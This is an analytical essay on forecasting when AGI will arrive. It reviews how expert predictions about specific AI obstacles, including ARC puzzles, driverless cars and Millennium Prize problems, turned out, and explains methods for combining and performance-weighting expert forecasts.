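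A forecaster can also be wrong about tests and wrong about work in ways that cancel out. Suppose she thinks AI will pass every relevant test in 8 years and will need another 6 before it can do whole jobs reliably, which puts AGI 14 years away. If the tests take only half as long as she expected, but the step from tests to jobs takes twice as long, AGI arrives after

$$4 + 12 = 16 \text{ years}$$

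She was much too slow about the tests, and her AGI date was still two years too early.

Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031 at the time, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree less about how fast test scores will rise than about how much a high score shows about progress toward AGI. Someone who agrees with Erdil could underestimate every score and still have little reason to change their forecast for AGI. Results that measure work, such as METR's trial and AI companies' revenues, should influence that forecast more, but in 2025 those two supported opposite conclusions.

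## What became of the obstacles experts named

A researcher who writes that AI lacks an ability is also predicting that AI will keep failing at certain things until somebody supplies that ability. If experts forecast a late arrival for AGI because they know of such obstacles, the obstacles should hold AI back for about as long as the people who named them expected.

AI can get past an obstacle in a weaker sense than the critic had in mind. An obstacle is solved if AI gains the missing ability, bypassed if AI gets the result without it, and redefined if people change what would count as success. Predictions often become famous by going wrong, so famous cases are a biased sample. We can therefore learn little from the share of obstacles that AI overcame early, and more from what each person said beforehand.

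### Common sense and coloured grids

In 2022, LeCun made the unusually clear prediction that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text what happens to an object on a table when the table is pushed. GPT-4 could answer correctly in March 2023. Most of its training text dated from before September 2021, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer from discussions of LeCun's remark.

Developers solved this narrow obstacle in about a year, using the method LeCun had ruled out. His wider claim, that AI needs a world model to plan with, could still be true, because describing how an object moves is easier than using that knowledge to control a robot. But he had offered the table example as evidence for the wider claim, so the example's failure should weaken that claim at least a little.

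François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles called ARC in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of them easy. Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to handle them. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and the much larger GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That June, Chollet helped launch a million-dollar prize for a solution and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that bigger language models wouldn't solve the puzzles without new ideas. Six months later OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to reason at length before answering, scored about 76%.

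Chollet seems to have been right about the obstacle, since years of scaling had barely helped and progress came from a new kind of training. But that training arrived within months of his warning, and he could not have predicted from his diagnosis whether it would come in 2024 or 2034.

He and his colleagues then released harder versions. According to OpenAI's table, scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% in May 2025 to 95% in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. People could solve all of them, but the best AI model scored under 1%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it remembers. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which allows a fair comparison between companies, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's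 own memory-management features. The 37-point difference came from the software, so OpenAI's engineers at least partly worked around whatever weakness remained.

Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that rule it is fair to replace a test after AI passes it, but the rule doesn't predict how many more tests there will be, so nobody can get a date from it. How long each test lasted may be more informative. The first lasted five years, the second at most 18 months and the third about six months, if the more generous harness counts. Developers were aiming at these tests by then, which probably explains some of the acceleration.

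### Cars, scans and household robots

Optimists also made predictions with specific dates. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which didn't happen. Most of the other predicted dates for driverless cars that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected were also too early. Waymo now carries passengers in several American cities without a driver. Its engineers solved much of the problem of driving, and bypassed some of the rest by keeping the cars to areas they had mapped in detail and having remote staff available to give advice when a car's software has trouble with a situation.

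In 2016 Hinton said that AI would overtake radiologists within ten years at most and that people should stop training them. The ten years ran out in November 2026, and hospitals still need radiologists. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This redefines the prediction, because his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if reading images is nearly the whole job.

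The obstacles that held AI back in radiology were mostly the practical ones described earlier, which an ordinary radiologist could have listed. This supports the argument that people who know more about the obstacles forecast later dates, but the relevant knowledge was about hospitals, and one of the world's leading experts on neural networks lacked it.

Brooks has the best-documented record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every New Year's Day since. He correctly predicted that driverless cars would spread far more slowly than car makers were promising. He also predicted that between 2023 and 2027 the field would agree on its next big thing after deep learning, and he later accepted that large language models had filled that role in 2023.

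One of Brooks's predictions about taxis looks too pessimistic. He thought that before 2032 no major American city would have a driverless service that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. But Brooks has stressed how much these services rely on remote staff, and his prediction still stands if "driverless" means that nobody helps at all.

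Many items on Brooks's list have the form "no earlier than", which is hard to get wrong. Someone who wrote "not before 2100" beside every item would also have scored nearly perfectly for years. Brooks was much more specific, and he did better than the executives. His record is good evidence that someone who has built and sold robots knows how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a product. It is weaker evidence about AGI, to which he gave a 50% chance by 2200.

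### Obstacles still in dispute

It is too early to tell who was right about continual learning, since Karpathy gave his ten-year estimate for useful agents only in October 2025. So far, developers have mostly worked around the problem by having models keep notes and reread them in later sessions. Karpathy didn't name a result that would count as solving it, so people can keep disagreeing about whether it is solved. Someone who cares only whether an agent gets better at its job might call it solved much sooner than someone who thinks AGI needs a network that changes as it learns.

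Reliability is similarly still an obstacle for some work but not all. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the best agents score below 20% on tasks that involve replicating an entire scientific paper. But if a computer can check the results, an unreliable system can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. This gets around the obstacle in mathematics and much of programming, but mostly not in medicine or management, where errors can do serious harm and are often discovered late.

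The sceptics have been more accurate about robotics. Companies have demonstrated robots folding laundry since 2024, but that doesn't prove a robot can work in any home at a person's speed. Some forecasters, including LEAP, have removed the obstacle by limiting their definition of AGI to non-physical work.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved one by then. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave about 10% or less. Superforecasters and the public made similar forecasts.

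Other forecasters were also cautious. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that machine-learning researchers thought AI would need more than ten years to solve a problem of this kind. In November 2025, 230 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved would be solved by AI (isinlor, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 2020).

In their written reasons, LEAP panelists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. It later emerged that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. A skeptical panelist cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious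 about any of the problems.

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that an internal system had found a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result by far the most important proof yet from an AI model, if it survives further scrutiny. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the cost at $6–10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices.

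Hassabis's prediction was about two months too early, and he was wrong about the company. He had a commercial interest in sounding hopeful, but he also knew more about what AI could do than the president of the Clay Institute did. The president knew more about the mathematics, but knowledge of AI was more useful for this question.

The second claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had seldom tried to predict when a proof would come. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a second Navier–Stokes proof, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the OpenAI proof covers statements C and D in the Clay Institute's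 formulation, and proving either is enough to settle the official problem.

### How far mathematicians have checked the proofs

OpenAI and Alpöge both supplied their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI's code passed, and NPR reported that mathematicians generally accept the result. They have learned little from it, because the 166-page manuscript is extremely hard to read.

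The Riemann proof exists only as code, about 17 million lines long. Specialists certified it as correct a day after its release, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the logic. The specialists also confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis, which matters because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that nobody outside the two teams had yet confirmed that either of the November proofs proved the intended statement.

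The second Navier–Stokes proof is less secure because, according to Hindustan Times, it depends on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, accepts that the Riemann proof has passed formal verification and describes the Navier–Stokes results as claims. The institute hasn't awarded a prize for either problem and says its evaluation will be "unhurried". Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from a "pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

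### Whether the doubters' reasons were wrong

By December 2026 the reasons that LEAP's doubters had given looked like this:

| Reason for a low forecast in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The problems need new concepts, and AI can only apply known techniques | Unclear until people understand the proofs |
| AI needs an entirely new architecture | Unclear, because both companies used internal models |
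| Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years | AI helped produce proofs for two more in under three months |
| The rules require at least two years between publication and a prize | Still true |

The first reason may have failed because AI can produce new concepts, or because these problems never needed any. There are some early hints of the second. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the November Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes that mathematicians already expected to work. On a very early look, the Riemann proof seems to him to draw on the full power of modern number theory. If that holds up, AI did not need new concepts because it could apply existing ones on a scale no person could manage.

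People also did some of the work. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude toward a simpler version of the problem before, in his words, it "far outpaced" him. OpenAI started its main effort after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster suspects that the company knew about his and Alpöge's approach, but OpenAI denies this. LEAP's question allows for human help, but a question about AI working alone would be harder to settle. The 17 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave a median of December 2035.

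Unlike the others, the point about prize rules concerns paperwork. If a journal publishes one of the proofs in 2027, the institute could award a prize in 2029 at the earliest. For the one problem that mathematicians had already solved, the prize came more than seven years after the proof, and the same delay now would run to 2034. Some panelists thought the rules made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet whatever AI achieved. They may have given 10% while expecting AI to find a proof quite soon, in which case the median understates how likely the panel thought a proof was.

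If the question resolves as yes by 2030, the median forecast of 20% will have a Brier score of 0.64, and an expert who said 50% will score 0.25. A single event can't show that 20% was unreasonable. But several doubters claimed that current AI fundamentally couldn't do this kind of work, and anyone who believed that should have given much less than 20%. For those doubters, the result is a serious failure, unless the companies turn out to have used a new kind of model.

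### Whether dates move when problems fall

Across the four AI Impacts surveys, the median year for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042 and the one for full automation of labour from 2136 to 2098, but these shifts did not track AI's achievements. Between 2016 and 2022, AI learned to beat poker champions and write simple Python programs, both on the survey's list of tasks. Over the same period, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the full automation date moved 28 years later. Researchers working from one list of problems would have little reason to move the two dates in opposite directions, although each survey had different respondents and some of the change may be noise.

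The large shift in forecasts came a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less: of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 were forecast earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Most of these tasks were expected in less than ten years, so one year was a noticeable share of the wait, but the wait for HLMI fell by about a third.

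Grace and colleagues report that, compared with the 2016 survey, respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 smaller tasks and earlier dates for only three. Yet by 2023 the forecast date for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. Expected progress on those tasks doesn't seem to explain that change.

LEAP repeated a question to the same 264 experts and superforecasters from summer 2025 to spring 2026, which avoids the problem of changing samples. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The experts' average rose by only 0.20, compared with 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.07 for the public.

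A rise of 0.20 isn't trivial. An expert's average rises by that much when she moves 20 percentage points of probability from "decade" to "century". In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome also rose from 38% to 53%.

The average doesn't show that individual forecasts moved in both directions. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point. Some may have forgotten their first answer, but if the changes were deliberate, people drew opposite conclusions from much the same AI news.

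A forecast of impact by 2040 isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive. LEAP first asked about AGI in spring 2026, also before either Millennium Prize proof was announced, and AI Impacts' latest answers are from December 2024. Neither panel's published AGI dates can therefore show how forecasters reacted to the proofs.

### Evidence that both sides would accept

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It looked for evidence that would bring 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, closer to agreement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. After eight weeks of debate, the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability that AI would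 cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether a group such as METR would find dangerous abilities in AI. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by around 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

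A question can matter to both sides of a disagreement about AGI dates and still do little to close the gap between their forecasts. Suppose Dana gives AGI by 2040 a 60% chance and Erik gives it 20%, and both think there is an even chance that researchers will solve continual learning by 2030. If researchers solve it, Dana would move to 80% and Erik to 30%, widening the gap from 40 points to 50. If they don't, Dana would move to 40% and Erik to 10%, narrowing the gap to 30. On average, the gap stays at 40 points.

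Now suppose they disagree about whether continual learning will be solved by 2030. Dana gives it a 75% chance, and would move to a forecast of 70% if it is solved and 30% if it isn't. Erik gives it a 25% chance, and would move to 50% or 10%. Their starting forecasts are still 60% and 20%, but the gap will shrink from 40 points to 20 either way. News about a near-term obstacle can be expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts only if they disagree about when the obstacle will be solved, or if the news would reverse which of them has the higher forecast. The small effect in the 2023 study therefore suggests that different expectations for the next few years weren't the main reason the two groups disagreed.

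That finding applies only partly to AGI dates. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, so they largely agreed that this would happen this century. They differed over whether AI would develop dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone and how well society would respond. Solving an open problem gives little evidence about those questions, but it directly affects when AGI arrives.

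The disagreement was partly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. A few years of test results wouldn't necessarily change these priors. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

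A small pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute had a more encouraging result on a question closer to AGI dates. Eight experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%, which reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. The study had 18 participants and the result they considered was hypothetical, so this is only a hint that the right technical evidence can settle much of a dispute about speed. The participants still disagreed widely about whether faster progress would lead to disasters.

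### When a small update is correct

The experts in METR's pilot hardly moved, which could look stubborn. But people who already expect something should learn little when it happens. If $A$ is AGI by 2040 and $E$ is a piece of news, then

$$P(A \mid E) \le \frac{P(A)}{P(E)}$$

If a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance and is 90% sure that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026, her AGI forecast can't rise above $0.4/0.9 \approx 44\%$ after AI solves one. If she had given a solution only a 10% chance, this limit wouldn't apply, and her forecast could reasonably rise much further.

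How far she should move her forecast depends on how much more likely the proof was if AGI arrives by 2040 than if it doesn't. If it was four times as likely, her forecast should rise from 40% to 73%. If it was only 1.2 times as likely, her forecast should rise to 44%, even if the proof surprised her. A decent argument for the lower figure is that a computer can check a proof but not a business plan, so success in mathematics may be weak evidence about the rest of the work AGI has to do.

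A stubborn forecaster can make the same argument, because after any obstacle is overcome she can decide that it was never very important. An outsider can distinguish her from a forecaster with a good reason only by what each said beforehand. In 2025, some LEAP panelists wrote that the Millennium Prize problems were beyond the current kind of AI. If they gave late AGI dates in spring 2026 for the same reason, they should give noticeably earlier ones when the institute next asks, unless the companies turn out to have used a new kind of model. Others had already pointed out that mathematics suits AI because its results are easy to verify, so it would be consistent for them to change their dates very little.

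## How expert forecasts are combined and weighted

AI Impacts' 2023 survey gives a date of 2047 for HLMI, and LEAP gives 2050 for AGI. Each date summarises many experts' answers, and the organisers had to choose how to summarise them. When individual forecasts are as far apart as these, that choice can move the date by decades. It also determines how much a few people who understand the open problems unusually well can influence the result.

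### Three rules and three experts

Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 70%, 20% and 3%. The simplest way to combine them is to take the mean, which is 31%. The median, or middle forecast, is 20%. A third rule uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The geometric mean of three odds is the cube root of their product:

$$\sqrt[3]{\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.03}{0.97}} \approx 0.26, \qquad \frac{0.26}{1+0.26} \approx 21\%$$

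All three rules give the experts equal weight, but they respond very differently when one expert becomes more extreme:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 3% | 31% | 20% | 21% |
| 95%, 20%, 3% | 39% | 20% | 35% |
| 70%, 20%, 0.1% | 30% | 20% | 8% |

The median doesn't change in either case. The mean is almost the same whether the forecast is 3% or 0.1%, although the second probability is one-thirtieth of the first.

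The method used to combine forecasts affects how much a well-informed minority can change the result. Suppose eight of ten experts say 20%, and the other two know something the rest don't. If those two have seen a breakthrough and say 90%, the mean rises to 34%. If they have found a serious obstacle and say 1%, it falls only to 16%. When most of the group gives a low probability, the mean therefore gives informed pessimists much less influence than informed optimists. The geometric mean of odds moves to 34% in the first case and 12% in the second, so it gives the pessimists more influence than the mean does. But it would give the same influence to two people who answered 1% without thinking. The median stays at 20% in both cases, so the two experts don't change it, whether they are well informed or not.

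These rules also count every forecast as separate evidence. Suppose seven colleagues of the first expert adopt her 70%, making ten forecasts in total. The median rises from 20% to 70% and the mean rises to 58%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people who state a timeline to say whose opinion they are relying on. Surveys could ask respondents to do the same.

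Equal weighting can also lead to the opposite mistake. For example, two experts might start with a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, then each learn of a different obstacle that divides the odds by four, so both say 20%. Someone who knew about both obstacles, and thought they were independent evidence, would divide the odds by 16 and say 6%. All three rules give 20%, which would be right if the experts had learned of the same obstacle, but we can't tell from their forecasts alone whether they did.

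Despite these faults, combining forecasts usually helps because individual errors partly cancel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median of XPT participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The median may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Most participants underestimated AI progress, and taking the median doesn't remove an error that most of them share.

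### What the rule did to the AI Impacts dates

In 2024 Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts. The original analysis took the mean of respondents' probabilities for each year, and he tried several alternatives.

Averaging years instead of probabilities did not work because a few people entered enormous numbers. When asked when full automation of labour would have a 50% chance of being feasible, respondents gave answers with a median of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years. The geometric mean of odds failed because many respondents gave chances of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Replacing the extreme answers with milder ones would have avoided this, but the result would then have depended heavily on the choice of cutoff.

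That exercise showed that, for these data, the ordinary mean gives roughly the same result as taking the geometric mean of odds after raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every probability above 90% to 90%. Adamczewski finds these changes hard to justify, because the survey itself asked people for the years in which the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

He chose the median, but stated "very low" confidence that it was better than the mean. He also gave equal weight to the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (full automation of labour), which the original analysis had kept separate.

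| What the figures combine | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for full automation is his recalculation; the published figure is 2116.)

The mean probability of full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because it can't get that high while a sizeable minority still gives full automation almost no chance. The median reaches 80% much sooner because that minority doesn't pull it down. At the early end, the median gives later dates than the mean, because the people who expect full automation soon raise the mean but not the median.

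Adamczewski pooled tasks and occupations partly because readers tend to pick one. Of the seven papers he found that cited either date, six cited only the earlier one, for HLMI. Pooling prevents this selection, but the resulting date, 2073, is a compromise between two contradictory sets of answers and may not be close to what many respondents believe. When he plotted the probabilities people gave to full automation by 2080 and by 2100, most clustered near zero or near certainty.

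His most useful recommendation is probably to show the range of opinion. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. He also prefers to quote the years when the probability reaches 20% and 80%, rather than a single median year. The choice of curve to fit to each person's three answers barely changed the combined forecast, even though some of the original curves fitted badly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

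### Correcting for who answered

A combined forecast can also mislead because some kinds of experts are more likely to answer than others. Murphy and colleagues compared the people who answered LEAP's first survey with those on its original invitation list, then adjusted the weights using a method pollsters call raking. Raking adjusts the weights so that the sample matches the list on one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the sample roughly matches on all of them.

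| Characteristic | Invited | Answered | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at a top AI laboratory | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Has ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

The average respondent from a top laboratory therefore counts about twice as much as before, and the average respondent with ties to effective altruism counts less than half as much. Earlier surveys of AI researchers generally lacked such corrections.

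The adjustment left the typical forecast unchanged, and the largest shift in any of the experts' combined forecasts was 0.38 standard deviations. This suggests that the mix of groups LEAP's organisers could identify didn't skew the forecasts much. But the adjustment can't correct for researchers who ignored the invitation because they think AGI forecasts are silly, unless they differ from the participants in age, employer or some other recorded characteristic.

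Raking is also meant to make the sample represent a list of experts, so the result is only as accurate as the forecasts of the people on that list. If they all tend to predict AGI too early, even a perfectly representative sample will have the same bias.

### How much weighting could achieve

Better weights can reduce only the part of the uncertainty that comes from experts disagreeing. To measure that part, Murphy and colleagues fitted a distribution to each expert's forecast, mixed the distributions together and split the variance of the mixture:

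$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within forecasts} + \text{variance between their means}$$

Suppose one expert expects a test score of 40% and another expects 60%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 100. The two means each lie 10 points from their average of 50%, so the variance between the forecasts is also 100. Half of the total variance therefore comes from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

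LEAP's real forecasts were divided almost the same way, with the experts' own uncertainty accounting for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%. Among members of the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%. Disagreement can also account for more of the variation when the forecast date is further away. In forecasts of the percentage of working hours in which Americans would use generative AI, it rose from 35% of the variation for 2025 to 47% for 2030.

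If somebody could identify the one expert to trust on each question, the 51% of the variance that comes from disagreement between experts would disappear. On average, the 49% that comes from each expert's own uncertainty would remain. The standard deviation would shrink by only about 30%, since the square root of 0.49 is 0.7, so even perfect weighting would leave a wide forecast, at least for questions like LEAP's.

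The mixture is useful for describing opinion, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Ranjan and Gneiting showing that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated. One reason is that a mixture doesn't add up what each expert knows, which made the average too cautious in the example of the two experts who each knew a different obstacle.

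### Cooke's classical model

Performance weighting gives more influence to experts who have done well on questions with known answers. The best-known version is the classical model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991. Researchers have since applied it to topics including ice sheet melting, volcanic eruptions and food poisoning.

Experts answer test questions, often called seed questions, in addition to the questions of interest. The researchers know the answers to the test questions, or will before the study ends, but the experts don't. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, for example, the test questions were about death rates within 30 days.

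For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for measuring how far the results depart from this pattern:

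$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test questions, $s_k$ is the share of true answers that fell in interval $k$, and $p_k$ is the share expected if the expert is perfectly calibrated (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score $C$ is the approximate probability, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large by chance.

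Take two experts who answer ten test questions about AI. For Farah, the true answers fall 0, 5, 5, 0 across the four intervals:

$$T = 20\left(0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.45} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.45}\right) \approx 2.1, \qquad C \approx 0.55$$

For Greg they fall 0, 3, 4, 3, so three of the ten results were higher than he had thought at all likely:

$$T = 20\left(0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.45} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.45} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.05}\right) \approx 7.4, \qquad C \approx 0.06$$

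Calibration can't be the only test, because an expert could do well by giving very wide ranges every time. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones:

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}$$

For question $i$, $r_{ik}$ is the fraction of the whole range that the expert's interval $k$ covers. The whole range runs from the lowest to the highest number any expert gave. It is extended to include the true answer if necessary, then widened by 10% at each end. If the whole range is 0 to 100, an expert whose three percentiles are at 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one whose percentiles are at 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

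An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, as long as calibration reaches a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w \propto \begin{cases} C \times I & \text{if } C \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } C < \alpha \end{cases}$$

The analyst scores the combined forecast on the test questions, as if it were another expert, and picks the cut-off that gives it the highest score.

Suppose Greg has an information score of 2 because his ranges are narrower, and Farah has a score of 1. Farah's product is 0.55 and Greg's is 0.12, so their weights are 82% and 18%. If she gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance and he gives it 10%, the combined forecast is 43%, compared with 30% under equal weights. If the cut-off were above Greg's 0.06, his weight would be zero and the combined forecast would be 50%.

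Real scores can be much further apart than Farah's and Greg's. *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies* applied the model to English primary-school teachers during the COVID-19 pandemic, using seven test questions. The highest calibration score was 0.18. The lowest was about 4 in a billion, which is the score when the seven true answers are all above or all below a person's ranges. The teacher with the lowest score had almost no influence on the result, while one of the best scorers had about a fifth of the total weight.

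### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Some early evidence suggests that the scores reflect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Louis Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers scored significantly better on both calibration and information when answering technical questions.

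*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than weighting them equally in 97% of 33 earlier panels, which had 321 experts in total. In the paper's own study for the World Health Organization, which examined what foods and other sources spread disease, performance weights scored better in 69% of 112 panels.

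The paper attributes the weaker result to how the study had to be run. The 72 experts were spread around the world, took part remotely and had never done this kind of exercise before. Only four had a calibration score above 0.05. Yet averaging each panel's forecasts with equal weights gave acceptable calibration, because the experts' errors partly offset one another. These equal-weight combinations were vaguer, with an average information score of about 0.5, compared with 1.56 for individual experts. Performance-weighted combinations averaged 1.14 but were usually a little less well calibrated than the equal-weight ones.

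The 97% and 69% come from a test that favors performance weights, because it scored the combinations with the same formula that set the weights, and on the same questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning* objects to earlier comparisons by Cooke and Goossens for the same reason. It would be fairer to set the weights using some of the test questions and score the result on the others. Aspinall and colleagues say that performance weights have won this kind of test too, but they couldn't run it on their own panels, which overlapped heavily. Cooke is also judging his own method here, so independent tests deserve more attention than these percentages.

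A second criticism, which Calleo traces to papers by Clemen and by Flandoli and colleagues, is that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, so an expert can sometimes raise it by giving answers she doesn't believe. All ten of Farah's answers fell inside her 90% ranges, which gave her a score of 0.55. She could have raised it by deliberately missing two questions, one in each direction, because the best possible pattern for ten questions is 1, 4, 4, 1, which scores about 0.83. Aspinall and colleagues reply that honesty is the best strategy in the long run, but no expert answers enough test questions for that long-run result to apply.

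More questions would help, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out that the organisers can ask only as many as the experts have time to answer.

### Test questions for AGI

No forecast of when AGI will arrive has resolved, so experts would have to be tested on near-term forecasts. The classical model allows this because the answers to its test questions can become known later in the study. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* applied the model to forecasts of drug resistance. LEAP already collects suitable forecasts. On many questions, its panelists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so the model's four intervals would simply be equally probable.

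The formula for $T$ assumes that the test questions are independent, but results in AI tend to arrive together. One strong new model can raise the scores on mathematics, programming and reading tests in the same month. An expert who didn't foresee that model will miss on all of them and look badly calibrated, though she made only one mistake, while an expert who expected fast progress for a poor reason will look highly skilled.

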